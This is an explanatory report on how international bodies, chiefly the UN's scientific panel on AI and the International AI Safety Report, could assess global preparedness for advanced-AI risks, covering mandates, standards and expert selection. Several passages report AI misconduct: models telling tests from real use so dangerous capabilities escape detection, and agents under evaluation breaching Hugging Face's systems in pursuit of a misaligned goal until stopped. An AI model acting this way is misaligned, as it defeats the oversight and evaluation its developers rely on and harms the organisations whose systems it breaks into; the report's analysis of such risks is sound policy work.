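# Assessing how prepared the world is for the risks of advanced AI

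## What a preparedness assessment is and who carries one out

A preparedness assessment of advanced AI is an expert group's judgement, requested by governments, of how ready the world is for the harm that such AI could do. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose systems, which can write text and code, make images and do many other tasks, and the AI agents that developers build on them. An AI agent plans and acts towards a goal with little human oversight, using tools such as a web browser.

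Demand for such judgements comes from the difficulty of deciding when to act. Officials who act early on thin evidence may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma. Assessors cannot remove it, but they can tell a minister what researchers know today, how sure they are and which questions remain open.

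### Other people's research, brought together

An assessment body is an organised group of experts with a mandate from governments. Its members read the published studies, decide how much weight each deserves, and set out where researchers agree and disagree, but the body runs no experiments of its own. UN member states asked for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the General Assembly resolution that created a scientific panel on AI. Such an assessment differs from a review article that a professor writes on her own initiative, because governments have asked the question and fixed its limits in advance.

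Several other kinds of work look similar to a preparedness assessment. Each would have a task in responding to, for example, telephone fraud in which a criminal uses AI to clone the voice of a victim's relative and asks for money.

| Kind of work | The question it puts to cloned-voice fraud | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Original research | How often do listeners take a cloned voice for the real person? | A new measurement |
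| Safety test of one model | Will this voice model copy a speaker who has not agreed to it? | A result for one version of one model |
| Audit | Did the company keep to the safeguards that its own policy or the law demands? | A finding of conformity or failure against set criteria |
| Regulator's decision | May the company go on selling the product, and on what terms? | An order with legal force |
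| Scientific assessment | What does all the evidence together show about the fraud and the defences against it? | A synthesis for governments, with no legal force |

Comparing studies can support conclusions that no single study could support alone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN Panel, compared two findings on the labour market. In the United States, relative employment had fallen by roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Danish data showed effects close to zero on employment, hours and wages. The Panel's members read the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. Most of an assessor's job is weighing objections to conclusions like this one. In this case, the American figure covers only the youngest workers, and some of the gap may come from differences in method.

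Assessors depend on everyone else in the table. A safety test can change what a company does with one product. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But the UN Panel found that developers largely design the safety tests of their own systems, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. AI has no standard equivalent of the independent testing that medicines and aircraft undergo. Experts who synthesise the evidence cannot remove this weakness by reading it carefully.

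### Preparedness and the words around it

In this report, preparedness means the ability to foresee, prevent, withstand and recover from the harms of advanced AI, judged against a stated standard. An older definition from disaster management, in the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's terminology entry *Preparedness*, covers the knowledge and capacities that governments, communities and individuals use to anticipate, respond to and recover from disasters. It leaves out prevention, which is reasonable for earthquakes. But people build AI systems and can decide not to release them, so a definition for AI has to include prevention. The standard matters because preparedness comes in degrees. For example, a bank that stops nine in ten fraudulent transfers is well prepared by one standard and badly prepared by another.

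The remaining terms are easiest to follow through one example. A man answers the phone and hears a clone of his daughter's voice, tearfully asking him to send money at once.

*Impacts* are the observed or plausible effects of AI on people, economies and institutions. The man's lost savings are an impact, and so are the hours that bank staff spend on his claim. Plausible further impacts are that people stop trusting familiar voices on the telephone and that AI agents place thousands of such calls without a human caller. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI-generated content for scams and fraud as well documented, but systematic data on how common and how severe the harm is remain limited. An assessor can therefore establish that the harm occurs but not how large it is in total.

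*Mitigation* covers measures that make a harmful AI capability or event less likely. For example, the developer of a voice tool can ask for proof that the speaker consents and close the accounts of customers who abuse it, and legislators can require developers to do both. These measures have known gaps. Some developers release open-weight models, whose core files anyone may download and run. The UN Panel points out that the producer of such a model cannot monitor its use or intervene, while others can remove its safeguards through further training. Safeguards may also work better in some countries than in others. The Panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages, which safeguards built around English-speaking users may miss.

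*Adaptation* covers measures that reduce the harm once a capability exists and criminals or others are using it. The man's bank can hold a first payment to an unfamiliar account for a few hours, his family can agree on a password, and police and banks can trace the money quickly and return it. None of these steps changes the voice model. The risk that remains after both mitigation and adaptation is the *residual risk*.

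Assessing a country's preparedness for this fraud means looking at every stage, including whether anyone foresaw it, how many calls fail, and how much of the money is recovered. Mitigation and adaptation sometimes overlap. A bank's delay limits each loss, and if it makes the fraud unprofitable, criminals will also place fewer calls. A workable rule is to sort measures by what they act on. Those aimed at the AI system and at the people who build or supply it count as mitigation, and those that strengthen the society around it count as adaptation.

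The word "mitigation" may mislead readers who come from disaster management. UNDRR's *Mitigation* (2017) defines it as lessening the adverse impacts of a hazardous event, for instance through hazard-resistant construction. The entry also warns that in climate policy the word means reducing the greenhouse gas emissions that cause climate change. A disaster manager would therefore call a flood wall mitigation, while a climate official would call it adaptation. UN CC:Learn, a UN partnership for climate training, attributes such confusion to the two disciplines having developed separately, each with its own vocabulary.

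The climate sense of "mitigation" applies here because it distinguishes action on the source from action on the damage. "Adaptation" also comes from climate work, but for AI preparedness it concerns only harm, whereas the glossary in IPCC's *Annex I* also includes exploiting beneficial opportunities. Writers on AI use the terms less strictly. For example, the UN Panel attributes the global South's exposure to misuse partly to limited "mitigation capacity", which seems closer to the sense used in disaster management.

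### The climate model and the call to copy it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for an AI assessment body. The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization established it in 1988, and 195 countries take part, according to *Climate Change Impacts and Adaptation*, a page on the Asia-Pacific adaptation platform AP-PLAT. Under a plenary, which is the highest decision-making body, Working Group I assesses the physical basis of climate change, Working Group II assesses impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, and Working Group III assesses mitigation. According to the IPCC's *Fact sheet AR6* (2021), the sixth assessment consists of a report from each group and a Synthesis Report, which also draws on three special reports from 2018 and 2019. This structure suits a preparedness assessment fairly well because separate teams establish what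 is happening, how it affects people and how to reduce the cause.

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, proposed a copy of the IPCC for AI. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023) argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what AI was, how fast it was developing and where the largest risks lay, and that they needed this before they regulated. The proposed International Panel on AI Safety would regularly evaluate the state of AI, its risks, its potential impacts and the likely timing. It would not do primary research or propose policies, because Suleyman and Schmidt thought both bring conflicts of interest. They also expected that a trusted body could get information from companies before any law required them to share it, which matters because companies do much of the most advanced work. Others proposed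 rival designs, but governments were by then about to commission something of their own.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* was commissioned in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, became its chair. He and his colleagues published an interim version in May 2024 (Bengio et al., 2024), with contributions from 75 experts and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, by which time more than 100 experts were involved. The writers have full discretion over the content and make no specific policy recommendations.

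The two full editions of the International AI Safety Report differ in scope. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The writers narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN Panel's work.

### The UN Panel

The UN took longer to set up its own body. In September 2024, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology. One of these, according to the United Nations, was to create an independent scientific panel on AI. Several months of negotiation in New York followed, as described in CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025.

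The resolution provides for 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, and for an annual report that is policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, meaning that the experts may inform a government's choice but not recommend one. The Panel does not cover military uses of AI. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, they first met in March, and they elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The Panel met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online before releasing its first report on 1 July. This was in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and other interested parties held in Geneva a few days later.

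The Panel had three months to assess a whole technology, which is very little time, and it called the result preliminary. According to the UN's summary, the central warning of the Panel's *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The summary lists findings in seven domains, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights, child safety and governance. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. Between reports, the Panel can issue thematic briefs, which are short assessments of a single question.

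### What the mandates leave out and the reports already answer

Neither AI body's mandate explicitly calls for assessing global preparedness. The General Assembly asked the UN Panel about the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. The IPCC's mandate, as Suleyman and Schmidt quote it, also includes "options for adaptation and mitigation", but resolution 79/325 has no equivalent wording. The International AI Safety Report comes closer. It aims to cover what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them, including by building societal resilience. But explaining how a risk can be managed doesn't establish whether a particular government or hospital is ready for it.

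Even so, published reports already answer much of the question. Both bodies are pessimistic about the ability to foresee harm. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The UN Panel adds that many standard tests have become so easy that they no longer separate a very capable model from a better one.

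Much is being done to prevent harm from advanced AI, but there is little proof that it works. Bengio and colleagues note that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most risk management initiatives remain voluntary. The UN Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics, and found that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured, so the number of instruments is weak evidence that they prevent harm.

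The ability to withstand harm and recover from it is harder to judge from the Panel's report. The Panel finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. It also cites a UN count of 118 countries that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. These findings concern expertise and participation in governance discussions, so they don't show whether a hospital would keep running through an AI-assisted cyberattack, or whether the man deceived by an AI clone of his daughter would get his money back. In a passage on AI agents, the Panel calls for building "preparedness", partly through closer work with the operators of critical infrastructure, but it doesn't define how much preparedness a country would need.

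## Setting the mandate and the standard of preparedness

The UN Panel has called for preparedness without defining it, and its mandate does not require a definition. A body assessing preparedness must decide five things before its experts start reviewing evidence: which AI systems to cover, which risks to cover, whose preparedness to assess, over what period, and how much preparedness is enough. Governments can make these decisions in the mandate or leave them to the experts.

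### Systems, risks, actors and time

A narrow mandate would cover only the most capable general-purpose systems. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) points out that these are a small part of AI, and that the restriction leaves out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already have large effects on societies. Assessors must also decide whether to assess the model alone or the product people use. The UN Panel holds that evaluators should examine the deployed system, including the model, its tools, its surroundings and its users. A bank's chatbot that answers questions and an agent that moves money may run on the same model, but a country needs quite different defences against their failures.

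Choosing which risks to assess is harder. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University, writing in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, notes that the MIT AI Risk Repository has grown to 1,600 entries in seven domains. Nobody can assess preparedness for all of them, and any selection has political drawbacks. Pouget and colleagues expect a narrow list to frustrate countries that worry more about missing AI's economic benefits, and a broad list to slow the work and give governments more to disagree about. The Irish representative on the advisory panel of the interim International AI Safety Report had already recorded a concern that the report's tone was "excessively negative".

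The assessors must also decide whose readiness to judge. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to the UN Panel, and most member states depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit. A verdict on the whole world should therefore cover governments, the companies that control the safeguards, and institutions such as hospitals, which have to keep treating patients during a cyberattack. It should also identify which of them are unready.

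Assessing preparedness for a particular date is hard because nobody can reliably predict when the next advance will come. AI research has no widely accepted method of long-term forecasting, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Experts' estimates of when AI will reach a given level of performance can differ by decades or even centuries. The UN Panel cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, a judgement about today's agents could be out of date within a year. Assessors can avoid part of the problem by tying the judgement to a capability instead of a date. For example, they could ask whether a country is ready for agents that can work unsupervised for a week. Officials would still need a forecast to decide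 how urgently to act.

### The terms of resolution 79/325

The General Assembly settled few of these matters for the UN Panel. It asked for an annual summary report, thematic briefs when the experts think them necessary, and up to two updates a year to the Assembly. The experts present the summary report at the Global Dialogue, and the UN Panel expects to have the next one ready for the Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

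| Choice | What the General Assembly settled | What it left to the Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | No AI for military purposes | Whether to concentrate on the most capable systems |
| Risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts all belong in the report | Which risks to include, and how much space to give each |
| Whose readiness | Nothing | Governments, developers, hospitals, banks or all of them |
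| Period | A report every year | How far ahead to look |
| Standard | Nothing | Everything, including whether to use one |

UN officials and negotiators explain this openness differently. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Panel's first meeting that its mandate was "intentionally broad", ranging from frontier systems to effects that people already feel. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, he also contrasted the Panel's scientific task with the policy-oriented work of an earlier UN advisory body on AI. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, is more critical. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), he writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text out of political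 expediency. Both accounts may be true, since governments that disagree on details can still accept a broad mandate.

On 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The brief considers control lost once people have no dependable way to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own, according to the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The Panel can therefore address a frontier risk within months, without waiting for its annual report. However, Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the Panel published this one in an advance unedited version.

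Under its rules, the Panel synthesises existing research, so its experts probably have no mandate to run an emergency exercise or survey the world's hospitals. If nobody has studied whether hospitals could keep working during an AI-assisted attack, the Panel can only report that the evidence is missing.

Member states could change this by giving the UN Panel new tasks, which it has said it is ready to take on. The UN General Assembly may also reconsider the terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

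### What the military exclusion removes

Negotiators tightened the limit to non-military AI as the talks went on. The second revision of the UN General Assembly's draft resolution, in June 2025, mentioned the non-military domain only in describing the Global Digital Compact. The third revision, later that month, applied the limit to the resolution itself, which "focuses on" non-military AI. The July revision extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and governments kept that wording in August. The limit appears only in the preamble, but the Panel treats it as binding.

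As a result, the UN Panel excludes all military applications, including lethal autonomous weapons and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain. It does cover misuse by non-State actors, but lists this among the questions on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, because although AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

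The line between military and civilian cases divides a single danger. The Panel may assess a case in which an AI system helps a member of a private group to grow a dangerous pathogen, but not one in which it helps someone in an army laboratory to do the same. Patients would need the same treatment in both cases, and in the first weeks it might not be clear who was responsible. Cyberattacks raise the same difficulty, though they do not appear in the Panel's statement of its scope.

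The exclusion weakens some parts of a preparedness judgement more than others. An assessor can still examine most adaptation, because disease surveillance, vaccine production and spare hospital beds help regardless of who released a pathogen. The exclusion affects estimates of the threat more, because they omit the best-funded users of the technology. It also weakens judgements about mitigation, since safeguards that stop a novice may do little against a state that can train its own model. The assessor also misses part of the response in countries whose armed forces help with cyber defence or disaster relief.

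The military risks that the mandate omits are still significant. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that Guterres, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, called it "an extremely dangerous development" that two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to weaponise AI. Limiting the mandate to non-military risks probably made it easier for governments to adopt the resolution without a vote. But any verdict the Panel reaches on global preparedness will cover only those risks, and should be labelled that way in its title or first line.

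### Rival designs for the mandate

Several groups had proposed mandates before governments chose this one. They disagreed mainly about whether a single body could be broad enough to win governments' support and still quick enough to keep up with the technology.

The narrowest design is the International Panel on AI Safety, which Suleyman and Schmidt promoted and which was modelled on the IPCC. In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) wanted the panel to cover safety and security, which they considered the most urgent problem, and to leave everything else to other forums. Its experts would follow technical and policy solutions as well as risks, using commonly agreed metrics and helping to produce them where none existed. Nothing in resolution 79/325 goes as far as helping to produce metrics, which a preparedness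 assessment badly needs. The design's weakness is that a body confined to the fears of the leading AI countries gives other countries little reason to take part. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Suleyman, who ran his own AI company, both helped write the proposal. Their involvement would not have reassured anyone worried about industry's influence.

Pouget and colleagues concluded in 2024 that no single institution could do the whole job, and proposed two. The UN would run a broad process covering benefits as well as risks. Governments would be closely involved, as they are in the IPCC, because officials who help to write a report are more likely to act on it. A separate body of independent scientists would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI alone. It would be freer to use unreviewed or company research and to discuss uncertain futures, which governments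 might otherwise bargain over. Pouget and colleagues warned against a UN process led purely by scientists, because it might dilute the content on AI risks and also lose the legitimacy that governments' involvement brings.

Governments have ended up with something close to that hybrid. There are two reports, which divide their subjects roughly as the paper suggested, and the International AI Safety Report has the narrower scope. But independent experts write both reports every year, and there is no slower track on which governments would work through the evidence with the scientists. The Panel chose loss of control for its first brief, which suggests that the feared dilution has not occurred so far. After only a few months, it is harder to tell whether governments will act on findings they did not help write.

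*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from Oxford University, proposed four permanent working groups: capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and AI's use for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Each group would matter to a different set of states, which was meant to keep them all interested in a single body. Each would also need different specialists, making it easier to balance regions and disciplines. The group on capabilities and risks would agree on a definition of risk and suggest thresholds for evaluating it. Thresholds are the beginning of a standard, so this proposal comes closer to a preparedness assessment than the resolution, which only has the Panel form working groups "as needed". However, none of the four groups would have been responsible for finding out whether defences work.

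Fournier-Tombs, who wrote after the resolution had passed, took the mandate as given and considered where the evidence would come from. The Global Observatory article describes four approaches that UN bodies already use:

- The UN collects and analyses data on the whole world, as the IPCC does.
- The UN assesses individual countries, as in the monitoring of food insecurity, where crossing a set level on a five-point scale can trigger intervention.
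- Countries assess themselves and report to the UN, as they do on epidemic risk.
- The UN publishes data and leaves the analysis to each country.

She expected the Panel to start with a global assessment. But to learn whether a country's policies work, it would need either the country's own reports or an assessment of that country, perhaps by an outside observatory. She also wanted the method to stay comparable from year to year so that people could tell whether AI policy was having the desired effect. Her argument is convincing, but comparable data do not show how much preparedness is enough.

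### The IPCC's division of labour without a common measure

Several of these designs borrow from the IPCC. Its three working groups can connect their findings because climate scientists can express most of the cause of warming in a single unit, tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent, and have temperature records going back to the nineteenth century. An expert on mitigation can therefore estimate how many tonnes a policy would prevent, a physicist can convert those tonnes into degrees of warming, and an expert on impacts can estimate, with less certainty, what that warming would do to harvests.

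AI has no such unit. Computing power is fairly easy to count, but a small model that anyone can download may do more harm through fraud than a huge one under strict controls. The length of the tasks an agent can finish is a better guide to capability, but it doesn't show who will use the agent or for what. The record of AI's effects is also short. Companies hold much of the data, and *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* reports that a review of major developers found they publish almost no information on their systems' impacts.

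It still makes sense to divide the work by question, with one team establishing what AI systems can do, another studying the effects, and others examining defences, because the work calls for different skills. Separating mitigation from adaptation may be even more useful for AI than for climate, because most countries have no leading developer within their borders. They can do little about mitigation except press for it abroad, but they can strengthen their own hospitals and banks.

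The IPCC's practice of passing numbers from one team to the next does not work for AI. Nobody can convert the fact that a safeguard blocks 90% of dangerous requests into the number of people who escape harm, so adding up the teams' results won't give the residual risk. The teams have to meet to discuss one risk at a time and reason through the whole chain from capability to recovery. They also can't treat the underlying science as a fairly stable base for the other groups' work, as the IPCC does, because AI capabilities may change while the experts are still writing about defences.

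Defenders of the analogy can reply that climate science was once young too. Scientists met at Villach in Austria in 1980 and 1985, governments created the IPCC in 1988, and it was 1995 before the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". An assessment body can therefore start before its field has settled and help it to mature. This is a good reply, but it assumes there is time for the field to mature. The same OECD article, from 2024, mentions industry insiders who expected human-level AI within three years. Even if they were far too optimistic, AI assessors are unlikely to get fifteen years to agree on their basic finding.

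### Four standards and one risk

Because no common measure sets a target, assessors must choose what to compare a country with. The four plausible standards are the government's own pledges, agreed good practice, a stress-test scenario and past outcomes. The choice affects the verdict. For example, if the next agents to escape a test after the Hugging Face incident broke into a hospital group's computers in a country with no leading AI developer, assessors could judge that country's preparedness differently depending on the standard they used.

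When pledges are the standard, an assessor compares what the government has promised with what it has done. The UN Environment Programme does something similar for climate. Its Emissions Gap Report compares the emissions expected under current policies and pledges with the levels that would meet the Paris Agreement's temperature goals, and its Adaptation Gap Report tracks planning, finance and action on adaptation. In the hospital case, an assessor could check whether the country's leader had signed the Paris Call for AI Security and whether any law or budget had followed. According to dpa-AFX, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had backed the call by November 2026.

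A government cannot reasonably object to being judged against pledges it chose itself. But a government that promises nothing cannot fail, and one that carries out half of an ambitious plan may look worse than one that carries out all of a weak plan. Climate assessors can correct for this by comparing pledges with the agreed temperature goals, but governments have agreed on no equivalent goal for AI. Checking governments against their pledges therefore shows whether they keep their word, but very little about how prepared they are for the risks of AI.

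The companion report to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) contains ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. They include least privilege (an agent gets only the access its task requires), traceable identity, interruptibility and human oversight. An assessor could ask whether the developer applied these principles to its agents, whether the hospital applies them to its own, and whether any regulator checks.

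This standard can find faults before anyone is harmed. It would probably have found some in 2026, since the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's default interpretation of the Hugging Face breach is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. But the Panel also leaves open whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can understand and plan around them. If they don't, a country might follow every principle and still be unprepared. Many of the ten principles also apply to those who build and run agents, so compliance with them doesn't measure how long the hospital would take to recover from harm caused by someone else's agents.

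Bank supervisors use stress tests to assess whether a bank would survive a recession of a given depth, and an assessor can test a hospital in a similar way. Suppose that on a Friday night, an AI agent from a foreign developer's test copies patient records and locks the booking system. The assessor would ask who would notice, and whether anyone has the developer's telephone number and the authority to have the agent stopped. The hospital might pass if emergency care continues throughout and staff restore the records within 48 hours.

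Of the four standards, this one best measures the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which published reports cover least. It also works for events that have never happened. However, its results depend heavily on who writes the scenario, and a hospital that copes with a locked booking system may still fail when an AI agent quietly alters drug doses. The UN Panel could not run such a test under its mandate, but it could compare results across countries if governments or researchers ran the same scenario in many of them and published the results.

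The last standard is how past incidents turned out. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it occurred together in a real system outside the laboratory. Prevention failed, but people eventually stopped the agents. This outcome is better evidence about preparedness than any checklist, though the Panel warns that stopping this incident does not assure control over more capable agents.

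The case would also reveal little about the hospital, which has fewer computer specialists than a technology company. A country without incidents may be well defended, lucky or unaware of them. It may also use very little AI and so, as Fournier-Tombs points out, face little AI risk. A standard that can be used to judge preparedness only after a disaster is useless for the worst risks.

The imaginary country could easily receive four different verdicts, because its leader signed the call, its rules cover most of the ten principles, it has recorded no break-ins, and its hospital fails the Friday-night test. The failed test should count most here because it comes closest to the harm in question. For frequent harms such as fraud, past outcomes should count most because banks and police see enough cases to measure how much money victims lose and recover. Pledges and good practice are more useful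 for explaining a result than for establishing one.

### Is "unprepared" a prescription?

A body that calls a country unprepared seems to come close to breaking the General Assembly's rule against prescribing actions. Pouget and colleagues explain that such a rule keeps scientists credible and out of political disputes.

The case against calling a country "unprepared" starts with the word's implication that the country ought to prepare. Using the word also involves a judgment about how much residual risk people should accept. Countries differ on that judgment, and it belongs to governments and voters. A government may knowingly accept more risk in return for faster adoption, or spend its money on malaria instead of AI incidents. Experts who call it unprepared are substituting their own priorities for that choice, even if they recommend no measures. The label could also have material consequences.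 At the Barbados summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that market access should depend on agreement to the Paris Call's principles, and a verdict from scientists could be used in a similar way.

A statement about readiness can be as factual as one about a bridge's load limit. "This hospital group could not restore its records within 48 hours" is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks should be done about it. The government may respond by buying backup systems, keeping AI agents off the network or accepting the risk, and the finding does not establish which it should choose. When the UN Panel reported in July that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, it was effectively calling them unprepared, although it did not identify any country. Other parts of the report come closer to advice. For example, it describes a UN-based platform as "one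 promising option" for talks between developers, states and scientists.

The objection holds when experts call a country "unprepared" without naming a standard, because the word then conceals a value judgement. They can avoid this by writing "unprepared by the standard that its own government adopted in 2025", provided that they did not pick the standard to produce the result. If governments have adopted no standard, the experts can report results for several levels, such as recovery within two days, a week or a month, and let readers decide which is good enough. The UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation provides a precedent for this restraint. According to Pouget and colleagues, it studies the levels and effects of exposure and explicitly stays away from safety standards.

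Governments may yet set a standard themselves. Guterres opened the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026 by calling on member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM, adds that he saw the summit as a chance to move towards comparable assessments and common terminology. By the summit's close, according to dpa-AFX, the call was for states to "begin discussions". If states agree on a framework by late 2027, the General Assembly will have it at about the time it can reconsider the Panel's terms, and could ask the Panel's experts to measure countries against it.

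## Choosing the experts and protecting their independence

A government that does badly in an assessment will want to know who the experts are, who chose them and who pays for their work. The answers differ a good deal between the UN Panel, the International AI Safety Report and the IPCC.

### How the UN filled 40 seats

The General Assembly appoints the UN Panel's members from a list that the Secretary-General draws up. The Assembly's rules required him to hold an open call with published criteria and pick people with outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, while balancing regions and genders. He also had to give "due consideration" to member states' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and employees of the UN system may not serve.

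Negotiators changed these rules more than once in 2025. The June draft (United Nations, 2025) limited how many members could share a nationality and mentioned nominations from governments. The July draft (United Nations, 2025) replaced the nationality limit with a limit by affiliation and dropped the mention of government nominations. The August resolution includes both limits and government nominations. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, describes the underlying dispute in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. His side wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, while negotiators from the global North opposed any channel for government influence on the Panel.

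The call for applications ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres announced his choices, 19 women and 21 men, on 4 February 2026. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists members from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa. Only China, Germany and the United States have two each.

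### The vote of February 2026

The General Assembly took up the list eight days later, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against the list, 117 countries voted in favour, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The UN's summary of the meeting includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

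The American representative called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence and urged the organisation to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The news agency AP (2026) reported that the United States also objected because it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and because it was concerned about "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

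The complaint about transparency has some substance. The UN has published its criteria, the number of applicants and the names of the successful candidates, but its FAQ does not explain how the reviewers chose 40 people from 2,600. The fear of authoritarian control is less convincing, because no country has more than two members and the Panel cannot regulate anyone. Even so, the objection matters in practice, because an assessment of advanced AI needs cooperation from companies in the United States, whose government has rejected the Panel.

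Ukraine abstained because its representative had "serious reservations" about one person on the list, Andrei Neznamov, a Russian specialist in AI regulation and ethics. The representative said that, on the information available, Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, which raised a potential conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list of 40 people as a whole, so Ukraine could not abstain on Neznamov alone.

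### Writers under a chair, and a bureau that governments elect

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and has ultimate responsibility for it. Under him, 33 writers worked on the 2026 edition, almost all of them from universities, institutes and think tanks in Europe or North America. No assembly votes on who the writers are. Bengio and colleagues explain in some detail who reviews the drafts, but not how the project selects its writers.

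Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Its members comment on the draft as technical advisers, and the writers decide which comments to accept. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries nominated members, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. China is among the 29, but the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, is not. The United States also voted against the members of the other AI assessment, although Americans work on both.

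Governments have a much larger role in the IPCC. They nominate candidates for its Bureau, the group of scientists who lead each assessment, and elect its members by secret ballot after intense negotiation. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) lists the regional quotas at the time, including eight places for Europe and five for Africa. Governments and other organisations also nominate authors, sending a CV and a list of relevant publications for each. The Bureau then selects among them by expertise while balancing regions, genders, institutions and disciplines (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*).

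IPCC governments elect the scientists who choose the authors. This gives governments some ownership of the result, and a country with doubts about one candidate for the Bureau can vote against that person alone. But a scientist who has annoyed enough governments may never get elected. The UN Panel's procedure reduces open bargaining over individuals, but it depends more on the Secretary-General and on reviewers whose reasoning the public cannot see.

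### What the members promise

Members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments or employers. They are also "experts on mission", a status the UN gives to people who carry out a task for it without joining its staff. According to the Panel, each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

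As a further safeguard, the three UN University staff who helped draft and edit the July report answered to the Panel on the report's content and to the university on administrative matters. The UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings.

A promise to take no instructions is useful, but it covers only the most direct form of influence. Employees who know which conclusions would embarrass their company can feel pressure to avoid them without being told. To address such less obvious pressures, candidates for the Panel had to declare any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their declarations up to date.

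But the General Assembly did not require anyone to publish these declarations. It also did not settle who judges them or what should happen when a member has a conflict of interest. On the day of the vote, the British representative urged the members to agree on their working procedures and publish them.

### How the IPCC came to have a conflict-of-interest policy

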